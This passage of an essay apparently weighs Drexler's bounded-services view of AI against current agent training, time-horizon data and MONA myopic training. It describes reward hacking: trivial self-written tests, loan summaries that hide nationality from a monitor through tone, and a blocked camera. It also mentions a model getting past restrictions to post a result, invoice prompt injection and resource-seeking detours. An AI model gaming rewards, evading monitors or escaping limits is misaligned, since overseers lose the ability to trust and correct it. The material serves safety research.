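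The race car comparison also fits a general model poorly, because the model must keep the abilities it needs for other tasks. At best, training can teach it not to use those abilities at the wrong time.

### What published rewards charge for

Published training rewards only partly meet Drexler's condition. Agent Lightning's reward depended only on the answer, and Cursor's reward penalizes effort least on long jobs. Drexler noted that developers could shape a system by penalizing computation by more than its real cost, but Cursor has a commercial reason to do the opposite on hard jobs.

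Side effects get less attention. GLM-5's checks for whether a repair broke anything else do penalize side effects, but only in the parts of a project that have tests. If the model fixed the fault but also left a program running in the background, the tests would probably still pass. OpenAI has published too little about its rewards to tell whether they include a broader penalty for side effects.

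Developers may see little need to limit a model's side effects during training, because they train models in sandboxes. A mess in a sandbox does little harm because the developer can discard it. The same mess on a customer's computer could be expensive, but the model may have had little training in telling the two apart.

A cap on the length of an attempt is a weak substitute for a penalty on each step. With a 30-step cap like the one in *RLAnything* and only an outcome reward, a success after 5 steps scores the same as one after 29, so the reward doesn't penalize off-task planning that fits under the cap. The bounded-optimization argument is therefore most convincing for short, routine jobs where the developer penalizes each step, and least convincing for long jobs.

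### Four tasks compared

The table applies the criteria to four kinds of work that companies now give to trained models. The entries describe typical arrangements, which a different scaffold could change.

| Criterion | Research query | Coding session | Errand on a computer | Navier–Stokes search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite deliverable | Mostly; a report could always be longer | Yes, if tests define success | Yes, such as a flight booking | Yes, a proof that a computer can check |
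| Cap on time and computing | Usually minutes | Usually, from minutes to days | Usually minutes | No fixed cap announced |
| Limited effects | Yes, if the model only reads | Yes in a sandbox, less so on a user's own machine | Weak, since the model uses live accounts | Yes, through isolation |
| No value placed on later events | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Learning kept separate | Yes, without lasting memory | Yes, without lasting memory | Yes, without lasting memory | Only partly |

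The length of a task is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The errand may be the shortest of the four tasks, yet its effects are the least limited. A model that books the wrong flight has already spent someone's money, whereas someone can reject a bad proof or a bad repair before it is used.

The search for a Navier–Stokes proof is the hardest test of the criteria, because Drexler mentioned proving theorems as work for intelligent systems that are neither agents nor situated in the world. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether smooth motion could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

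The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The work on this problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million tokens per agent. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would have been about a century, though many probably joined later. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

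The deliverable was precisely defined, but nobody could know in advance how much work a proof would take. Two of the official problem's four versions ask for a proof that the fluid's motion stays smooth, and the other two ask for a proof that it can break down. OpenAI gave the two sides to separate groups of agents. It describes no budget fixed at the start, and its researchers increased the resources during the work. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other famous problems to this one.

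They also replaced the model partway through with a version that had more training, and used Codex to combine the most useful ideas from different groups into new prompts. Each version of the model may well have been fixed while it ran, but the search as a whole did not separate learning from performing the task.

Drexler's example still holds, but less strongly. OpenAI's success with agents suggests that companies will use them even for tasks that might not need them, though it doesn't prove that a theorem prover has to be an agent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. People chose the problem, divided up its versions and decided where to send more agents, while the agents worked out the mathematics.

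### Limits in the scaffold and limits in the model

A task can be bounded because the scaffold stops the model from going further, or because going further would not help complete the task. Minsky's chess example shows that a narrow goal does not guarantee the second kind of limit, because a model asked to play the "best possible" game could always use more computing power to improve its moves. A laptop can already meet a more limited request, such as beating an ordinary opponent by this evening.

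A time limit, which was part of Drexler's answer to Minsky, certainly helps, but a simple calculation shows that it protects short tasks much better than long ones. Suppose a system has $H$ hours left and could spend $a$ of them getting more computers, which would then multiply its speed by $k$. The detour leaves it with the equivalent of $k(H - a)$ hours of work, compared with $H$ if it just continues. The detour pays when

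$$H > \frac{a\,k}{k-1}$$

If a system could double its speed by spending an hour getting more computers, doing so would be worthwhile on any job with more than two hours left. It would make no sense when translating one sentence, but at the start of an 88-hour search it would let the system do the equivalent of 174 hours of work. The system also needs a way to get the computers, which a good scaffold can prevent, and the calculation leaves out any penalty for trying.

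Something like this detour happened during the Navier–Stokes search, but it was OpenAI's researchers who took it, by moving agents over from other problems. Drexler had expected AI systems to gain resources mostly this way, by delivering something valuable enough that people give them more. He called such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow toward light, and argued that a whole system can have them even if no component wants more resources.

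The two kinds of limit produce the same behavior until the scaffold's limit gets in the way of the task. A model with no use for going further would then stop and report the problem. OpenAI's long-running model instead spent about an hour getting past restrictions to post a result. Its task met the first criterion because the deliverable was finite, but the deliverable didn't limit how the model could produce it.

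Engineers can inspect limits in the scaffold, but those limits have to withstand a capable model's attempts to get around them. Limits on information may be sturdier than limits on action. Drexler pointed out that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, even if it communicates with other components in a code that no person can read. A stored copy of the internet works partly in this way, because agents can read its pages but cannot send anything to the live sites.

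An experimenter could look for limits in the model by giving it far more time, access and computing power than a job needs and seeing how much it uses. If the model finishes a small repair and leaves the extra resources unused, that is some evidence that it values only the repair. The evidence would be weaker if the model suspected it was being tested.

### How long the tasks have become

If resource-seeking pays only on long tasks, we need to know how long the tasks are. METR's time horizon is the usual measure, but, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it does not record how long a model can run by itself. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

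$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. In practice, success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

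In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

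*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and found that the trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

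The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people also adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

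These measurements cannot show whether models are moving beyond bounded tasks, because METR includes only bounded ones. Its tasks are self-contained, a program can score the result, and each run has a limit on time and tokens. METR also counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a long task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault. A longer time horizon means that models can finish larger jobs like this. The jobs still end, but they leave more time in which a detour could be worthwhile. Models usually work several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person 12 hours might take a model about three, which is past the two-hour mark in the earlier example.

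Outside benchmarks, models manage shorter tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared companies' internal data with estimates of METR's time horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The size of the gap is striking, though some gap is unsurprising because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task and often depends on knowledge that nobody has written down.

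METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays that models remained weaker where a task called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

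This pattern gives Drexler some support. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, so companies have a reason to train models on tasks with a definite deliverable, and models have become best at such tasks. But a task that is easy to score can still have no natural end. For example, a program can check a bank balance, and maximizing one is among Drexler's own examples of a dangerous objective.

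### What lasting memory changes

Lasting memory weakens the separation between learning and performance. Drexler thought this separation was easy to maintain in digital systems, because engineers control what a system stores. He also recommended giving different problems to fixed, memoryless copies of a system. Each answer is then a one-off decision, which makes it harder for the copies to cooperate in deceiving a client.

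*The Resource Frame* accepts that complex work will make lasting knowledge and accumulated skills valuable, but Drexler argues that a system can have both without a lasting self that wants to survive. In his example, many copies of a deployed system share weight updates based on what all of them have encountered, so the knowledge continues even though no individual does. He seems right that useful memory doesn't require a survival drive. But the fifth criterion concerns whether one task changes the next, which can happen without a self. In the trading experiments, some models continued an earlier model's drift just because they inherited its record.

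Shared weight updates preserve much of the criterion's purpose, since a developer can test each new version before releasing it. But notes that a model writes for its own later use can change how it does the next job without any such test.

Notes can also undermine the other criteria. Suppose a coding service maintains a company's software in sessions of at most 30 minutes, and each session leaves notes for the next. If the scaffold starts 48 sessions a day, the service runs continuously without exceeding its cap. Its task, "keep the tests passing", has no final deliverable. Each session can affect what happens after it ends, for example by recording a password that a later session might use. A limit on single sessions would not address any of this, so the company would need a budget and an end date for the whole series.

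The company could also delete the notes regularly, but the service would lose much of its value. The company could preserve more of that value by keeping facts about the project, such as how to run its tests, and deleting everything else. Someone would still have to judge borderline cases. For example, a note that the test server has spare capacity at night is a fact about the project, but it could also be the start of a plan to use that capacity.

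## One general agent model or many narrow services

A company that sells coding help, web research and invoice processing could use one general agent model for all three or build a narrow model for each. In 2019 Drexler expected combinations of narrow parts to cost less and perform better. If he was right, competition alone would push developers toward the bounded components that the services model depends on.

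### The transfer argument

Drexler imagined a single system that could hold conversations, drive vehicles and do AI research. Developers would train it end to end, from raw input to final result, without separate parts. This approach would have a clear advantage if practice at one task improved performance on the others, an effect researchers call transfer. Citing 2017 work by Yee Whye Teh and colleagues, he noted that transfer was difficult even between similar video games. He saw no reason to expect more transfer between tasks as different as driving and conversation.

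He thought developers would do better to combine focused parts. A system that learns only from roads may know little about children chasing balls, who are rare on roads but common on playgrounds. A component that had learned about people in many settings could supply that knowledge. Separate parts would also let engineers train and test each ability intensively.

Pretraining has since supplied most of this shared knowledge. A language model learns about children and balls before anyone trains it for a particular job. Drexler was right that such knowledge had to come from outside the task, but it ended up in the same weights as everything else the model learns. Companies now sell the same model for coding, research and computer use.

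Differences in scoring between tasks have also become less of an obstacle. Drexler pointed out that researchers who trained agents on several Atari games could not just add up the scores, because the games use different scales. GRPO mostly avoids this by comparing each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. Two attempts at a game that score 10,000 and 12,000 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two attempts at a code repair that score 0 and 1.

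The transfer argument also has a gap, because a model trained on both code and web search could match two specialists even if training on code did nothing for web search. Its developer would then have one model to maintain instead of two. Specialists would be the better choice only if training on one task made a model worse at others, or if specialists were much cheaper to run.

### What training in one domain does to others

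In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models in one simulated environment at a time and tested them in five. WebShop is an imitation online store, SearchQA has questions to answer with a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting Minecraft items, ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and BabyAI is a grid world. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100.

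| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training a model in one environment raised its score there by an average of 41 points, but raised its scores in the other four by an average of only 3.4. Of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments, 15 rose and 5 fell. The 3-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, with average gains of 51 points in the training environment and 3.3 in the others.

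Training on SearchQA produced the largest gain, which was on WebShop. Before training, the model tended to paste its whole instruction into the store's search box, while the trained model searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI produced the largest loss, also on WebShop. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step, which the model may have come to rely on. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

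*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports more harm to performance outside the training environment. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning in one of four environments. All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. For example, training in WebShop raised the model's success rate there by 28.7 points, but lowered its success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks from 21.9% to 17.0% and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 14.1% to 9.0%.

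Some of this harm seems avoidable. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to what the model saw during WebShop training, its success rate on household tasks was 25.8%, higher than before the training. They suggest that the extra text makes a model rely less on patterns specific to one environment. The loss on Sokoban shrank but did not disappear.

Developers can train one model in several environments, so these results don't necessarily favor specialists. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the TextCraft specialist, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training on a mixture of all five environments also gave consistently strong results. One model can therefore nearly match several specialists. This undermines Drexler's conclusion more than his premise, since transfer between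 unlike tasks was weak in these experiments.

Larger models may transfer more. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, which involved things like spreadsheets and calendars but no software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It ran formal tests in 73% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and its changes to the code were about a quarter as long as before.

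Of the 731 coding problems, the trained model solved 77 that the original had failed, but the net gain was only about 42, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Before reinforcement learning, Ritchie and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so some of the improvement may come from imitating that model's approach. They did only one training run, and their employer, Surge AI, builds training tasks of this kind.

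Transfer within a single field looks stronger. In *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026), a tool-use skill learned by reinforcement learning on movie-related services improved success in all 20 service categories left out of training. Success rose from zero to 16.7% in advertising and from zero to 11.1% in text messaging. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025) reports that a model taught to use a code interpreter on mathematics problems could also use it well in other kinds of reasoning.

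In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks and saw gains on all six coding benchmarks they used. Two of these used scaffolds that were absent from training. One required building complete systems over several hours, far longer than any training task, and the model's successes rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20. On another benchmark, the original model's failures were mostly near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge about software.

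According to selection theory, varied training should favor general strategies such as checking one's work. These strategies make a general model more useful, but they also mean that training for one service can change how the model behaves in another.

### The case for small models

The economic case for narrow components now rests more on running costs than on learning. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, defines a small model as one that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device to serve one user. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper says that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, and that developers can adapt a small model in a few hours on a graphics chip.

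Much of an agent's work is repetitive calls to a model whose output another program has to read. A model trained to produce one exact format should break that program less often than one that can produce dozens. The position paper suggests that companies record the calls their agents make to a large model, group similar ones, and fine-tune a small model for each group on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. They can also use distillation, training the small model to copy the large one's outputs.

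The paper estimates that small models could handle 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These estimates are judgments about what each system uses its model for, and nobody replaced the models to see whether the systems still worked. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends using small models by default and large ones as a fallback for hard cases.

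Size alone is a poor guide to how well a model works as an agent. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) analyzes 900 records of agents at work and finds that Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, was only marginally better than the 32-billion-parameter Granite 4 Small in a few scenarios. DeepSeek V3.1 did better than DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture, and the paper credits reinforcement learning after pretraining. These results support using cheaper models, but only if they get good agentic training.

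NVIDIA's researchers concede that a large provider can keep its chips busier than a firm running its own specialist, which might cancel the savings. A further problem is that a small model's mistakes accumulate on long tasks. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, therefore compare models by the energy they use per completed task. If each step takes energy $e$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent repeats a task of $n$ steps until every step succeeds, the expected energy is

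$$E(n) = \frac{n\,e}{p^{\,n}}$$

In their example, a small model gets 95% of steps right and a large one 99%, but the small model uses a tenth of the energy per step. On a one-step task, the large model uses 9.6 times as much energy per success as the small one. On a 20-step task it uses 4.4 times as much, because the small model completes 36% of its attempts and the large one 82%. The two use the same energy per success when $(0.99/0.95)^n = 10$, where $n$ is the number of steps. This happens at about 56 steps, and on longer tasks the large model uses less.

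Siraj and Barbati found the same pattern when they measured 15 open models on two kinds of artificial task. On 20-step tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per success as one with 27 billion. On 100-step tasks, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. This measure counts a failure only as wasted energy, so it overrates unreliable models for jobs where a failed attempt can send a wrong payment.

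Very small models also fail in more basic ways. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that a half-billion-parameter model wrote prose in 18% of the steps that called for a tool. For instance, it might say it had canceled a meeting without calling the function that cancels meetings. In *Rethinking Scale* (2026), small models made more errors as agents with tools, or as teams of agents, than when they answered directly. Single agents often filled their context windows with their own growing record, and teams often failed to hand work over. Drexler's preferred design depends on such handovers, so its drawbacks include the difficulty of coordination as well as the price of each part.

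Small models therefore have their clearest advantage on short, repetitive tasks, where there was little reason to worry about goal pursuit anyway. Large, general models tend to be more cost-effective on long tasks, which give a system the most room to form its own plans.

### A role set by a prompt

Drexler's later answer was that general ability can support focused roles, and the simplest way to assign a role is to tell the model what its job is. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants with particular jobs, listing what each should answer and what it must refuse. They then gave these roles to 20 open models and asked them plainly off-topic questions from a general-knowledge test.

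| Model | Off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 25.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 80.4% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Mistral (24B) | 99.9% | 73.1% |

So a prompt can almost completely narrow what a model does, but whether it succeeds depends on the model. Mistral refused nearly all off-topic questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of legitimate ones. Size doesn't explain the differences, since a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters refused 99% of off-topic questions. Newer models probably follow such prompts better.

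Even a perfect score would show only that the model did not use an ability, not that it had lost it. Training a model for one role also only partly removes its other abilities. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the success rate of the model trained for shopping fell by about a fifth on household tasks. The race-car argument of 2019 assumed that optimization would strip out unneeded abilities, but ordinary fine-tuning of a general model does this only slowly and as a side effect. A small model is narrower mostly because it had less ability to begin with.

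### Reading an invoice

Suppose a firm wants to extract the supplier, invoice number, date, total and bank account from every invoice it receives. It could fine-tune a small model on 50,000 labeled invoices or prompt a general agent model to return the same fields. On an ordinary invoice, the results might be identical. Each invoice takes one step, so the small model would keep nearly all of its energy advantage. The general model would be easier to change, because adding a field takes one more line in the prompt instead of a new set of labels.

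The two would differ more on unusual invoices. If the total is missing, the small model will probably leave the field blank or copy the wrong number. The general model might add up the items, which is what a good clerk would do. If its training had taught it to satisfy automatic checks, it might instead invent a total that passes the firm's validation. With access to email, it could look for the original order or write to the supplier without being asked, though some firms would welcome that.

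An invoice can also contain instructions, such as a line telling the reader to update the supplier's bank details in the firm's records. Either model might return a fraudulent account number, but only the general model is likely to be able to interpret and carry out the instruction, which it could do if the scaffold gave it access to those records. The firm can prevent this by giving the model no tools, calling it once per invoice and rejecting any output that isn't five fields in the right format. The general model is then almost as confined as the small one, though it can still influence the contents of the fields.

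Testing is still easier for the small model. If either model processes 3,000 test invoices without serious misbehavior, and those invoices resemble the real ones, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 100 cases in 100,000 invoices. But any case the tests miss in the small model will almost certainly be a wrong field, whereas the general model could do something the testers had not thought to look for.

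The firm could also combine the two, as NVIDIA's researchers recommend for mixed work, by having a general agent call the small model whenever it needs to read an invoice. The extraction would then be a service much like Drexler's translator. But the general agent would still decide which invoices to pay, and replacing more of its routine calls with small models would not narrow that decision.

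## Training components only on short steps

A firm whose agent decides which invoices to pay could try to limit the agent by training it on each decision separately, with no credit for what happens later. Training would then stop reinforcing plans that extend beyond the current decision, and people or ordinary code would join the decisions into a process. This would fit the services model, because components would learn only bounded steps and any longer plan would have to come from the composition layer.

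*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an early statement of the idea from the nonprofit research group Ought, recommends breaking tasks down in a way people can understand and supervising each reasoning step directly, instead of optimizing a whole system for its final results. One reason is that in long-range forecasting or policy, there may be no result to score for years. Ought also expects systems trained on results to game the measures of those results.

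Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes a version from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. The AI thinks inside a sandbox, where it can read a stored copy of the internet but can't contact anyone, then proposes a single action, such as sending a particular email. For a small fraction of proposals, auditors pause the run and rate the proposal before anyone carries it out. The training program uses that rating to reinforce or discourage only what the AI did since its previous action. The rest of the time, a simple script can carry out the proposals, so the system can work without a person at every step.

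### Myopic training and its lookalikes

Suppose a coding model works in two steps. It writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and the outcome reward is 1 if the program passes the model's own tests. The program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests, such as checking that an empty list stays empty, every time. An overseer also reads the tests before the model writes the program, and gives thorough tests an approval score of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2.

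Training on the outcome reinforces trivial tests. If the model writes trivial and thorough tests equally often, the average reward is 0.8, so trivial tests get an average advantage of +0.2 and thorough ones −0.2. Training the test-writing step on approval alone reinforces thorough tests instead. The average score is then 0.55, so thorough tests get an average advantage of +0.35 and trivial ones −0.35.

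The model trained on approval will look worse because it passes its own tests only 60% of the time, but it may still be the better programmer. If thorough tests catch every faulty program, and only 10% of the programs written for trivial tests work, then the model trained on approval produces six times as many working programs as the other model.

Several other training arrangements sound as though they would have the same effect. The table shows the average credit the test-writing step would get under each. Where an arrangement combines approval with the outcome, approval counts for a tenth as much as the outcome.

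| Training arrangement | Thorough tests | Trivial tests | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long episode, outcome reward only | 0.60 | 1.00 | Trivial |
| Short episodes, each scored on the later outcome | 0.60 | 1.00 | Trivial |
| Long episode with step-level scores added | 0.69 | 1.02 | Trivial |
| The same, with a discount factor of 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.52 | Trivial |
| The same, with a discount factor of 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | Thorough |
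| Myopic training on approval | 0.90 | 0.20 | Thorough |

Ending the episode after every call does not by itself make training myopic. The developer could still score the test-writing call by whether the program later passes. Philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in the report *Scheming AIs* that developers can use short episodes to train for long-term goals. He thinks this makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely, just as long episodes do.

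Scoring individual steps within a long episode does not remove the later reward. To favor thorough tests in this example, approval would need more than 57% of the outcome's weight, since 0.7 × 0.57 is about 0.4. If five later programs depended on the same tests and each earned its own reward, approval would need nearly three times the weight of each reward.

Discounting shrinks later rewards without removing them. In this example, a discount factor of 0.1 is enough to stop training from favoring trivial tests, but training would favor them again if the difference in the later reward were five times as large. In strictly myopic training, rewards from later steps, however large, don't affect how the training program adjusts earlier steps.

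### The MONA objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed myopic training at Google DeepMind into a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a_t$ that maximizes

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r(s_k, a_k)\Big]$$

The sum is the expected value of everything that follows if the model carries on with its policy. MONA drops the sum and maximizes

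$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A$ is approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later. In the test-writing example, $r^I$ is zero and $r^A$ is 0.9 or 0.2. To implement this, the researchers split each recorded attempt into one-step episodes before computing the update. The rest of the training program can stay the same.

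A model trained this way can still act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward" in their post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*. With the usual kind of foresight, "foresight-via-optimization", the model learns through training which early actions lead to high rewards later. The overseer can forecast a step's effects in almost any way, including by using the model's own explanation of the step or weeks of human research, but must not look at how the step turned out.

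The researchers also proved what each kind of training gives a model an incentive to influence. Their analysis uses a diagram with an arrow from every event to the events it affects. Training encourages control over something if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the action's score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, while in MONA they stop at the current step. A model trained with MONA therefore still has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is, but not to set up a high score for later.

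MONA would not reduce performance if the overseer's approval exactly matched the future reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn, because training would then find that policy. If approval instead matched the future reward that a human expert would earn from each position, the trained model would do at least as well as the expert. It could do better, since an expert who habitually makes one move may rate the position after another move more highly. Both results assume exact forecasts and perfect optimization, which no real overseer or training run provides.

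Developers can also choose a horizon between these extremes, where training counts the rewards of the next few steps in full and ignores all later ones. A longer horizon usually makes a model more capable and gives it more opportunities for hacks, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

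### Trivial tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

One of the MONA experiments closely resembles the test-writing example. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, and this rating counted for a tenth as much as passing the tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

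After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program for the same problem that does sort. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the model's own tests and lower on hidden ones.

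The ratings in this experiment did not account for test coverage, so they did not favor thorough tests over trivial ones. MONA still prevented the hack, because the later reward could no longer reinforce it. This is the strongest point in the method's favor, since a developer who could recognize every bad step could penalize those steps without MONA.

In another experiment, the model summarized a synthetic loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. Cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and the applicant's nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. A right decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

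Ordinary reinforcement learning produced near-perfect scores and almost no penalties. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the change. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the reward for the decision could influence how the model wrote the summary.

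The protection disappeared when the researchers based approval on results. They had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used that model's score as the approval. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the frozen model toward the right answer. This happened even though rewards never passed between the trained model's own steps, because the approval depended on a simulated outcome.

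The last environment is a 4×4 grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then earn reward for pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data the MONA team released. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used this hack 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. MONA training used an ideal overseer, whose forecasts came from a policy that already did the task properly. The resulting agent never used the hack and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

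Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with one that learned from examples. One small classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behavior, another did the same for the hack, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. Heath also ran most configurations only once. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether a learned overseer would stay safe once it guided the agent well enough to succeed.

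Long-horizon training does not always find the hack with the highest reward. Farquhar and colleagues also tested repeated auctions, in which two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents sometimes explored such deals but never settled on one. In the three successful environments, the researchers had designed the task so that hacking would increase reward and be easy to see, and the two environments with language models had only two steps. The experiments are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive for a multi-step hack, but they provide little evidence about how much it reduces performance on long tasks where the ordinary reward is sound.

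### Rewarding tool calls and separating planners

Most training that scores individual steps or tool calls aims mainly to improve performance and is not myopic. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on every step of a solution worked better than feedback on the final answer. OpenAI used this feedback to train models that judge solutions. It also saw a safety benefit in rewarding reasoning that people endorse.

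Hu and colleagues describe TRICE, a method for long chains of tool calls that strengthens calls that contributed to a correct final answer and weakens unhelpful ones. Each call gets its own credit, but from the outcome. In the test-writing example, such a method would probably reinforce trivial tests, because they reliably contribute to a pass. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out step scores that developers work out backward from results.

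Training a planner separately from its tools is also not the same as training it only on short steps. In AI-SearchPlanner, the large answering model stays frozen, but the small planner still learns to run a whole search. Separate training therefore confines any resulting goal pursuit to the planner without preventing it.

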